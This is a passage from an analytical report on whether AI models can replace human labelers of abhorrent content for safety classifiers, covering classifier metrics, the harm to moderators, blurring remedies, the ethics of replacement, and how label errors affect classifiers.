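# Using AI instead of people to label abhorrent content for safety classifiers

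## How labels make and measure a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that scores content as violating or not violating a stated rule. Social networks, search engines and AI companies run these classifiers on more posts, images and videos than any human staff could look through. A classifier learns what counts as a violation from labels, which labelers make by comparing each example with the rule and recording a verdict. Labelers have usually been people, and they had to look at abhorrent content to label it. Exposure means a person's viewing, hearing or reading of such content at work. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) name relief for human moderators as the main benefit of automation. They add that the people who train the models face much the same thing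 as moderators.

AI models can now assign labels too. Whether they can replace the people who view the material without making the classifiers worse depends on what the material is and what the labels are for.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning imagery or text that records or depicts the sexual abuse of a child, is hard to label because the label is a legal judgment that can depend on the age of the person shown, and because tools whose developers had no access to examples often do the labeling. Gore, meaning graphic imagery of injury or death, is easy to recognize in extreme cases, but rules tend to depend on how graphic it is and why it was posted, and people may post the same footage to taunt someone or to report news. Extremist content is hard to label because the label depends on the poster's stance. The rule in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* bans content that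 praises, supports or represents terrorists or organized hate, so a labeler has to work out what the person posting a clip meant by it.

### From a written rule to a removal

Take a video from the scene of a bombing, on an imagined platform that bans graphic footage unless someone posts it to inform others.

The published rule is too loose to apply, so operations staff first turn it into enforcement guidelines, then build a screen for reviewers to work on and train the reviewers. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lays out this sequence. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the guidelines as black-and-white codes that leave frontline reviewers almost no discretion. They are meant to produce consistent decisions from reviewers, and then from the models that engineers train to predict those decisions.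 If the guidelines misstate what the platform wanted, a classifier trained this way will reproduce the error.

Then people have to produce the labels, which is slow. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers take a couple of months to train, then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need further rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months. On the imagined platform, one of these reviewers watches the bombing video, reads the caption, and marks the video as violating.

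The video and its label form one training example. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels across the whole collection, so no single example has much effect. When a user uploads a different video a month later, the classifier returns a probability that it breaks the rule, say 0.7. Engineers have already used labeled items kept out of training to set thresholds that meet a target for missed violations or false alarms. Prediction and action are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a different system that determines whether to delete the item, demote it or send it to a person. If the threshold is 0.95 for removal and 0.6 for human review, the new video goes to a reviewer, whose verdict can be added to the training collection.

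Detecting CSAM can also lead to a report. Meta's services sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Over 2 million of them concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. Platforms can identify exact copies of known files without a new judgement by matching each file's digital fingerprint, or hash, against a list. Classifiers are most useful for files that nobody has listed yet.

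Newer designs need fewer labels for training. CoPE, a small language model, takes the written policy as part of its input, so a platform can change the rule without collecting new examples. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. On three Meta moderation tasks, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to imitate tens of thousands. Using fewer labels could greatly reduce people's exposure to abhorrent content even without an AI labeler, but it does not reduce the need to check the result.

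### The three jobs of a label

The reviewer's verdict on the second video both decided the case and supplied a training example. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes reviewers who decide on content as "simultaneously training and refining" the technology. Labeling covers three jobs: training a classifier, measuring it, and deciding a single case. They are easy to treat as one activity because the same verdict can serve more than one of them.

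Training a classifier takes many labels. Some can be wrong, though mistakes that recur on one kind of content do more harm than scattered ones. The labeled items also have to be ones the classifier can learn from. Meta wrote that, under an earlier way of ordering its review queue, many human decisions had not been much use for improving its technology because reviewers were spending their time on mild or plainly harmless posts. Those posts still needed a decision, even though labeling them did little to improve the classifier.

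Measuring a classifier takes fewer labels than training one, but no later step corrects errors in them. Meta, for example, labels a sample of Instagram content to estimate how much violating content people see. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which had altered how reviewers labeled the samples. Without that explanation, people reading the chart could have concluded that Instagram's filters were failing.

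The same problem may affect a more recent figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and attributes the rise to real-world events. But Meta had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the rise could come from a new labeler. Most other categories held steady, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a change of labeler could affect gore alone.

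Deciding a case differs from labeling to train or measure a classifier because each error directly affects someone: a user loses an account, the police receive a false referral, or an abusive image stays up. Under the plan for AI-first enforcement in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), models make most ordinary decisions, while people still handle appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, train the models, and measure their performance. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), also from Meta, reports that automated systems already decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person, and that human effort has moved to measurement.

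Pinterest divides the work differently, with a large language model producing nearly all the labels it uses for measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model labels a daily sample of what users saw. Pinterest uses these labels only for statistics, not to remove posts, and keeps the labeler separate from its enforcement classifiers.

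### Ground truth, recall, precision and prevalence

Scoring a labeler or a classifier requires ground truth, the labels that count as correct. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly define "correct" as consistent with the platform's own written policy, and they don't claim any truth outside it. In practice the ground truth is often a gold set, a small collection labeled by policy experts. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, arrange labelers in a pyramid, with the people who wrote the policy at the top, then trained specialists who build the gold set, then team leads, and at the base the large review workforce and the models. On a gold set of adult content, language models did about as well as one non-expert reviewer and worse than the specialists. Tian and colleagues also distinguish agreement from correctness. Labelers who agree with one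 another but not with the gold set have probably all misread the policy in the same way.

For some material, criminal law sets the standard. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, drafted accuracy standards for technology that detects terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, both of which British law defines by lists of offences. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) asks developers to test outputs against expert human judgement where possible, and makes an allowance for developers who built their tools without access to the data. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September.

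The rest of this report relies mainly on four measures. Prevalence is the share of content, or of views of content, that violates the rule. Counting by views gives more weight to posts that more people saw. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rule. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.

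Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 items, of which 0.2% are abhorrent. It catches 90% of those (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false positive rate). The 0.2% is close to Meta's figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook, though Meta counts views rather than items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the rule | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not violate | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
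| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

Precision is 180 / 1,178, or about 15%. A classifier that catches nine violations in ten and errs on one harmless item in a hundred is still wrong about most of what it flags, because harmless items outnumber violating ones by 499 to 1. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Meta reports a precision of around 91% for its removals on Facebook. To match that at the same prevalence and recall, f would have to fall to about 0.018%, or one false alarm in roughly 5,600 harmless items. The comparison is loose because Meta's figure covers all its policies and methods. A platform can improve precision by raising the threshold, which lowers recall, or by adding a second check on flagged items. Traditionally, a person does this check, and in this example would look at 1,178 items to confirm 180. The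 other 998 may also be disturbing, since Dobi and colleagues found that their labeler's false positives were rarely benign and typically only just permitted.

Recall is harder to measure because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it requires finding violations among the items left up. Here only 20 of those 98,822 items violate the rule, so a reviewer sampling at random would go through almost 5,000 items for each miss. When Pinterest estimates prevalence, it deals with this scarcity by sampling more heavily from content with many views and high risk scores, then weighting each item to correct for the uneven sampling. This made the share of violating items in its samples 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. It also exposes anyone labeling the sample to 6 to 11 times as much violating content, which is a good reason to have a model label it instead.

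Rarity also distorts measured prevalence. Counting all 1,178 flags as violations would give a prevalence of 1.18%, nearly six times the true figure of 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that even at f = 0.1%, about half of all measured positives are false when the true prevalence is 0.1%. A standard correction subtracts f from the measured prevalence and divides by r − f, which here recovers the true 0.2%. But the correction needs a very accurate estimate of f. Using 0.9% instead of 1% gives 0.31%, and using 1.1% gives 0.09%. Estimating f that accurately requires people to check many harmless items, though this is less distressing than checking abhorrent ones.

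A model that suits one labeling job may not suit another. Compared with a single non-expert reviewer in one Pinterest policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower and recall 14 points lower, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a false positive rate 3.3 points higher and recall 4 points higher. Claude is probably better for estimating the prevalence of rare content, because false positives can greatly inflate the estimate, while Gemini is probably better for finding violations that a person will then confirm.

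Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when few items should be flagged. The example classifier scores 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. EU reporting rules still call for accuracy alongside precision and recall, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the rules don't define the term.

Percentages are also easy to misread when their base isn't stated. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two rates for the same errors. Mistaken removals were about one in ten of all removals, but less than one in 1,000 of all items posted. The second part of the EFF article repeats a leaked figure that Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. If this were a false positive rate, the algorithms would have deleted most harmless Arabic posts. It is more likely the share of deletions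 that were wrong, which would mean a very poor precision of 23%.

### What "replace" and "worse" have to specify

The question of whether AI can replace human labelers leaves open whose exposure to abhorrent content would end, which job the model would take over, and how to measure whether the classifier gets worse. The people spared could be the specialists who build a gold set of a few hundred items, the reviewers who label thousands for training, or the moderators who work through flagged posts all day. The choice of measure matters because lower recall leaves more abuse online, while lower precision means more legitimate posts are removed.

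The comparison also needs a human baseline, and human performance varies with the number of reviewers. In the same Pinterest policy area, a majority vote of three non-expert reviewers had recall 3.3 points higher and a false positive rate 1.9 points lower than a single reviewer, so a model that looks adequate compared with one reviewer can look poor compared with three.

If a model labels the training data for a gore classifier and specialists label the gold set, an experiment can measure how much recall the classifier loses, at the same false positive rate, compared with one trained on the majority votes of three reviewers. If the model labels the gold set as well, the experiment still produces a result, but a mistake the model makes in both sets will count as a correct answer.

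## What exposure does to reviewers, and ways to reduce it

Specialists who build a gold set and moderators who work through flagged posts differ greatly in their exposure. Exposure has at least five parts: how many items a person sees, how severe they are, how long the viewing lasts, whether there is sound and motion, and how much control the person has over what appears and when. Reducing one part can leave the others unchanged; for example, muting videos doesn't reduce the number in the queue.

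*Evaluating Image Modification as a Harm Reduction Approach in Content Moderation* (Lewitzka and Takarangi, 2026) cites an estimate that moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 of the less clear-cut cases a day. At 2,000, a moderator working an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Some items take much longer, and a moderator can't scroll past them as a user can. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter on misinformation, said that moderators must "watch the video to the end" to find exactly where it breaks a policy.

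The outsourcing firm TaskUs reports that its moderators put child abuse, violence, animal abuse and illicit sexual content in the worst group, and bullying and attacks on religion or race in a milder one. This ranks what people find disturbing, which may not match what makes them ill. Das, Dang and Lease argue in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020) that reviewers feel less emotional strain when they know they can limit what they see, even if they never use the option. Quotas for speed and accuracy add to the strain.

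The best evidence of harm concerns how often people see distressing material. There is a little evidence on how much control they have, and almost none on sound and motion, because the main experiments with mock moderators used still images.

### Surveys and diagnoses

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is probably the most useful survey. It covers 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company serving the entertainment industry. The moderators completed the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of these moderators, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 33.75% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

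An earlier anonymous online survey, which Spence and DeMarco set out to replicate, had found higher rates of 34.6% and 47.6%. Nobody knows how many people saw that survey and ignored it, and traumatised moderators may have been more willing to answer. But its respondents had also averaged over four years in the job, compared with less than two for those at the company, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Neither survey had a comparison group doing similar work without the exposure, and the company survey missed anyone who had already quit because of the work.

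Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. This looks more like a step than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, since the two less exposed groups barely differ. The estimates are also imprecise, and the first difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.4 points. In addition, the question concerned content that the moderators *found* distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more of the same queue distressing, in which case depression is partly causing the reported exposure.

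*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results. The researchers, who are employed by TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators for up to 18 months while the firm offered resilience training. Their main measure was secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from contact with other people's suffering. The average stayed low, at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout, resilience and satisfaction with helping others all got slightly worse.

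This is some evidence that moderators don't inevitably deteriorate in their first year or so. It is weak evidence that the training protects them, because there was no untrained group. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, and the first measurement came after an average of two months in the job, when some harm could already have occurred. Only 131 people had data at the last measurement. They averaged 20.2 at the first, which implies about 21.8 for the other 180. That gap is small and could be chance, and some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the more stressed people were leaving.

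The highest rates come from Kenya. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 former Facebook moderators and classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Stockwell doesn't name the diagnostic instrument. The 144 were volunteers from a group of 185 people suing Meta and its contractor Sama. Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%.

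The bigger problem is that people with symptoms have more reason to join a suit that alleges trauma. The assessments were also evidence in the case. The selection effect may be weaker than it sounds, since the litigation grew out of a dispute over a dismissal, but the 81% still can't be applied to moderators in general. Foxglove, a non-profit backing the claimants, says the work inflicts lifelong PTSD on "almost everyone who moderates", which goes far beyond this evidence. The assessments do suggest that the harm can last. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many of the moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they had stopped the work.

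In 2020, Das and colleagues wrote "We really do not know" about the prevalence of PTSD among moderators, and this is still about right. The surveys measured distress rather than PTSD, and the diagnoses came from a lawsuit. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the work can cause serious illness in some people. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a case from their hospital in Barcelona of a moderator with PTSD, and Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was work-related.

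Other legal outcomes are weaker evidence about whether the work causes injury. In 2020 Facebook settled a US case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury, and, according to RMIT, agreed to provide counselling. But a company can settle without a court deciding whether the work caused the injuries. In Kenya, the High Court ordered Meta and other companies to provide moderators with proper medical and psychological care (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya*, 2023). That dispute continues. Muthoni (*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*) reports that another 30 people have sued, and Ngugi (*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026) describes a rights group's call for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

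### People who label for AI companies

Some people label abhorrent content only to train models. The best-known are the Kenyan contractors who labeled text for a filter that OpenAI built to keep such material out of ChatGPT. RMIT, drawing on a 2023 Time magazine investigation, reports that they earned less than $2 an hour for labeling some of the most extreme content. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how people who had worked on ChatGPT joined moderators for Meta and TikTok in demanding that the companies answer for the human toll.

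Reading about abuse is probably less harmful on average than watching it, because text has no sound, motion or imagery, though no study seems to have compared the two directly. Text can still affect people badly, even when it is far milder than the descriptions of abuse a safety labeler might read all day. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds language collections for research, reported in 2000 that labeling ordinary news articles gave workers nightmares and left them feeling overwhelmed, according to Das and colleagues.

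AI companies also employ red-teamers, who try to get a model to produce harmful output and then document it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that red-teamers, unlike moderators, have to invent the harmful scenario as well as look at the result. One person who tested safety guardrails for Meta described spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile", according to RMIT. Using a model to label finished content would not spare red-teamers from having to invent these scenarios.

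The evidence for both groups is mostly testimony and comparison with moderators. It shows that some of these workers suffer, but not what proportion do, and researchers have not published anything on either group comparable to Spence and DeMarco's survey.

### Blurring, greyscale and other partial remedies

Meta responded to the Kenyan diagnoses by saying that moderators can set their review tool to show graphic content blurred or in black and white. Facebook introduced such settings in 2019, along with an option to mute sound. If these settings worked well, there would be less reason to replace human reviewers with AI.

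Das and colleagues tested blurring on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker sorted nine images into sexual, graphic or safe content. Some saw the images unblurred and some with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, clear in small patches by clicking, or clear temporarily by hovering over a patch. Afterwards the workers rated their mood and said how they would feel about doing this as a job.

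| Display | Accuracy against unblurred images, in percentage points | Workers who would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear | +0.4 | 18% |

The strong fixed blur made the work seem less draining, but workers got many more images wrong. Hovering gave about the same relief with no loss of accuracy or speed, and Das and colleagues recommend it. The result is promising but may not hold up. Judging by the percentages, each group had only 30 to 40 people, who spent about 15 minutes on the task and then had to imagine doing it as a career. Roughly half of the source images were cartoons or other synthetic images. Hovering also did not significantly change negative mood.

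Lewitzka and Takarangi ran larger, preregistered experiments and found no benefit. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. The workers judged each image against rules modelled on Facebook's. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither greyscale nor blurring significantly affected mood, anxiety or these intrusive memories. The blurred group had about 42% more intrusive memories than the group that saw the originals, though this could easily be chance.

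Professional moderators can choose their settings, so in the second experiment 365 workers picked a format for the whole task. Only 16% picked greyscale and 14% blur. Of those who kept the original images, half said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose a modified format did no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusions. They also found their intrusions somewhat more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen to modify the images. Yet most of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less impactful. This is a reason for caution about any remedy supported only by people's reports that it helped, including the hover result.

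Accuracy hardly changed in these experiments. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, workers caught an average of 13.4 to 13.7 in every format. But this test was exploratory and very easy. Lewitzka and Takarangi had chosen a blur light enough for people to identify the images, and had excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. Borderline images, where the verdict depends on a small detail, would be a better test.

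The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. A light fixed blur leaves an image clear enough to judge but also clear enough to disturb people, while a heavy one makes it harder to judge. People may also fill in what they can't see. In Lewitzka and Takarangi's study, the group shown blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. Control over each image, such as hovering to reveal it, could still plausibly help where a single setting for the whole shift does not. Even then, a reviewer applying a rule about how graphic an image is will often have to uncover the worst part of it.

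The only test on working moderators took place at Google in 2019, and both Das and colleagues and Lewitzka and Takarangi describe it. Moderators used the normal display and then a modified one, for two weeks each. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced it among 37, who found the blurring irritating. Neither changed negative mood. The moderators all knew the display had changed and may have expected it to help, which could explain part of greyscale's benefit. Greyscale is inexpensive and seems to do little harm to accuracy on the most violent images, so it makes sense to offer it, but not to rely on it to prevent PTSD.

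More selective tools use AI to choose what to hide. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring only part of an image reduced viewers' negative feelings by about 26% on average, and 96% of viewers could still interpret the image, mostly from the parts left clear. *Image Safeguarding* (Bethany, Wherry and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that classifies an image, writes a reason and blurs the smallest set of regions needed to change the classification. It categorised harmful images with 93.9% accuracy and isolated the unsafe regions with 81.8% accuracy. A system like this could hide the abuse while leaving a tattoo or a landmark visible to an investigator. But it needs a model that already recognises the harmful part, so it is likely to protect reviewers least from unfamiliar content.

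A written description of an image could let a reviewer label it without looking, or at least prepare to look. *A nervous wait* (2023) found that Instagram's blurred warning screens made people anxious before they saw an image and did not soften their reaction to it. Adding a brief description seems to help. In *Beyond the blur*, a thesis from Flinders University, people uncovered images least often when the screen described the content, and they showed no sign of extra distress. Unlike Instagram users, however, moderators often can't leave an image covered. If a model writes the description and the reviewer decides from that alone, any mistake in the description carries over into the label, so the model has in effect done much of the labeling.

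Muting videos and using still frames seem sensible because they remove sound and motion, and a few frames take less time to review than a video. But they can also remove evidence, since a threat may be only in the audio and the moment that breaks the rule may fall between two frames. A reviewer could start with silent stills and open the full video only if the stills don't settle the case, but this needs testing on real queues. Matching files against known ones avoids these trade-offs for exact copies.

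Remedies aimed at the reviewer have a mixed record too. In *No evidence of protection*, imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the content did not reduce harm. Savio and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and the experienced ones then reported more stress. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. In *Content moderators' strategies for coping with the stress of moderating content online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who dealt with CSAM. Social support stood out as important to them, which might be a reason to worry about leaving the remaining work to a few isolated specialists.

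### The moral argument for replacement

The case for having models do the labeling depends on five premises, some better supported than others.

1. Viewing abhorrent content for a living seriously harms some of the people who do it.
2. Somebody or something has to label that content, because otherwise more of it will reach the public.
3. Labeling it does not harm a model.
4. The classifier that results is good enough that any extra harm to users, victims and wrongly accused people is smaller than the harm the reviewers avoid.
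5. No reasonable change to the job would protect reviewers nearly as well.

The evidence of harm to reviewers is strong enough to support the argument for reducing their exposure. That argument depends only on there being *some* serious harm, so it would hold even if the true rate of PTSD were a small fraction of the Kenyan figure. A lower rate would still matter when weighing the harm to reviewers against the drawbacks of a worse classifier.

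Labels are needed, but Liu and colleagues' results with a few hundred examples show that the need is smaller than current practice suggests. Das and colleagues state that exposure cannot harm an algorithm, which is why they see moderation as one of the jobs people would most want to automate. They give no argument for this claim, and it would need one if there were serious reason to think that models can suffer.

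The display settings that companies cite are a poor alternative to replacing reviewers with AI. Lower quotas, shorter periods on the worst queues, better pay and real control over each image may do more, but the studies described here haven't tested most of these changes properly. The case for replacement is therefore weaker than if employers had tried them and failed. But reviewers would still have to view the material, and the Kenyan moderators' condition a year later suggests that treatment afterwards is not enough.

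Most of the disagreement is about the quality of the classifier. A reviewer who removes a video early may spare thousands of people from seeing it, but most of them would have seen it once, while the reviewer sees such things every day, so the two harms are hard to compare. Missing an image of an abused child can also mean that nobody looks for the child. Bad automation can add to reviewers' work as well. A former moderator for a Meta contractor told Bloomberg that odd automated removals led to appeals, which he had to handle on top of his quota (The Star ran the article as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*).

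Critics also point to lost jobs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a contractor in Barcelona cut 2,062 workers after its contract with Meta ended, and that a union is challenging the cuts in court. Losing a job is a serious harm, and it would be strange to replace reviewers for the sake of their welfare and then ignore what happens to them next. But job losses are a weak reason to keep paying people to look at abuse that nobody needs to look at. The company should instead pay for severance, retraining and continued treatment, which the savings on wages could help fund. If it keeps all of the savings, the reviewers may well end up worse off, even if the policy spares the people who would have taken the job after them.

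The objection that replacing reviewers with models moves the harm onto fewer people is harder to answer. Suppose 100 reviewers each see 50 abhorrent items a day, 5,000 in all. Models take over most of the work, but 2,000 of those items still need a person, and the company keeps 10 reviewers. Total exposure falls by 60%, but each remaining reviewer now sees 200 items a day, and these are probably the harder cases. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as automation took on more of them. Whether the average moderator saw fewer depends on how many moderators were left.

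The best response depends on how harm accumulates. If the jump at daily exposure in Spence and DeMarco's data is real, a company should spread the remaining items across more people so that nobody looks at them every day. If people differ mainly in how well they cope, as TaskUs assumes when it screens applicants, a small group of well-supported volunteers would be better. The evidence doesn't settle which is true, but companies could find out by tracking each person's exposure, including that of people who leave, instead of reporting only the total.

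Finally, some reviewers value the work. Savio and colleagues found that average satisfaction with helping others was in the high range, and half of Spence and DeMarco's moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Adults may reasonably choose a distressing job that protects others, as paramedics do, if they know the risks and have other options, but someone earning less than $2 an hour may have few alternatives.

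A Nigerian moderator whom the Bloomberg article calls Kevin took up the work because he didn't want other people to see what he had seen. He now says "We are depressed. Real depression", and plans to leave. He expects the AI that his corrections help to train to replace him, and to let a lot of violent content through. If a model removed the videos as reliably as he does, he would still lose his income, but other people would be spared from seeing them, so much of his objection depends on how often the model gets it wrong.

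## How labeling mistakes pass into a classifier

Some labeling mistakes harm a classifier much more than others, so a model's error rate is only part of what matters. A model that mislabels one item in ten may do little damage if the classifier can still learn well despite those mistakes, but even one error in fifty may cause the classifier to miss something important.

Here, a classifier has degraded if its recall or precision on real traffic falls, either overall or for one kind of content. Overall recall may barely change when a classifier stops catching a rare kind of abuse, so each kind has to be considered separately. The definition uses real traffic because test sets usually contain a far larger share of violations than a platform does, which inflates precision.

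Random label error is unrelated to an item's content. It occurs, for example, when a tired reviewer hits the wrong key or a language model's answer varies from run to run. Systematic label error recurs on a particular kind of content. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on some linguistic styles.

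### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose a video has probability p of violating the rule, given everything the classifier can detect about it. The labeler mislabels violating videos at rate a and safe ones at rate b. A video can then get the label "violating" in two ways. Either it violates and the labeler is right, which has probability (1 − a)p, or it is safe and the labeler is wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). A classifier that learns to predict these labels will learn the sum:

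learned score = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which a and b can differ from item to item.

If a poor labeler misses 30% of violating videos and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, a classifier trained on its labels learns to give a video a score of 0.68p + 0.02, where p is the true probability that the video is violating. A video with p = 0.9 scores 0.63, one with p = 0.5 scores 0.36, and one with p = 0.1 scores 0.09. These scores are too low, but they still rank the videos correctly. The ranking stays correct whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the labels carry no information and every video gets the same score, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses.

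The thresholds do have to change, because a threshold of t on the true probability corresponds to (1 − a − b)t + b on the learned score. A removal threshold of 0.95 becomes about 0.67. If engineers leave it at 0.95, the classifier will never remove anything, because its highest possible score is 0.70. They can find the right threshold with a fairly small set of correctly labeled items. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) treats it as well known that errors of this kind change only the threshold of the best classifier.

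This result assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to fit it. Menon and colleagues cite an older proof that some standard training methods, applied to simple linear classifiers, can do little better than guessing even when the errors are random. Limited data is the more common problem, and it is worst for rare content. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct "violating" labels, just as they can in a classifier's output. Suppose 200 of 100,000 items are violations, and a labeler misses 5% of them (a = 5%) and wrongly flags 1% of the other items (b = 1%). About 84% of its "violating" labels will be wrong. In theory the ranking would still be preserved, but the classifier has only 190 real violations labeled as such to learn from.

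The usual remedy is to label a collection with many more violations. If half of the 100,000 items violate the rule, only about 1% of the "violating" labels are wrong at the same error rates. In practice b would probably rise, because the safe items in such a collection tend to look suspicious.

### When the errors follow the content

A hypothetical training set for a gore classifier contains 10,000 violating videos, 500 of which are drone-strike footage posted to celebrate the deaths. Two labelers each miss 5% of the violating videos. The careless labeler misses them at random, while the selective labeler marks all the drone-strike videos as safe and labels everything else correctly.

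| | Careless labeler | Selective labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Violating videos labeled correctly | about 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| Drone clips labeled correctly | about 475 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Drone clips labeled correctly, with ten times the data | about 4,750 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Best likely recall of the classifier | close to that with perfect labels | about 95% |
| Best likely recall if drone clips grow to 30% of violations | close to that with perfect labels | about 70% |

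More data corrects the classifier trained on the careless labeler's labels, because the correct labels on drone clips outnumber the mistakes 19 to 1 and the classifier learns the majority pattern. More data from the selective labeler adds more examples of drone clips labeled as fine, and the classifier learns to pass them. It might still catch a few that resemble other gore, but it should catch fewer as it learns the labels more exactly.

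A gold set may not distinguish the two labelers. If it had 200 violating videos, about 10 would be drone clips, and both labelers would score around 95%. The difference would become obvious, and matter most, when a war started and drone clips made up much of the traffic.

Systematic error can do harm even when a labeler gets most videos of a given kind right. Suppose a labeler mislabels 20% of drone clips and 2% of other videos, whether or not they violate the rule. By the formula, a drone clip that certainly violates the rule will score 0.80, while other certain violations will score 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 on perfect labels is then equivalent to about 0.77 for drone clips and 0.93 for other videos. A platform that uses 0.93 for everything will never automatically remove a drone clip, because none can score above 0.80.

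Some patterned errors are fairly harmless. Menon and colleagues show that, under certain further conditions, the ranking is preserved if mistakes are most common on borderline items. They think this pattern is a reasonable description of human labelers. A labeler that is reliably wrong about clear cases is therefore more worrying.

### Whether models make random mistakes

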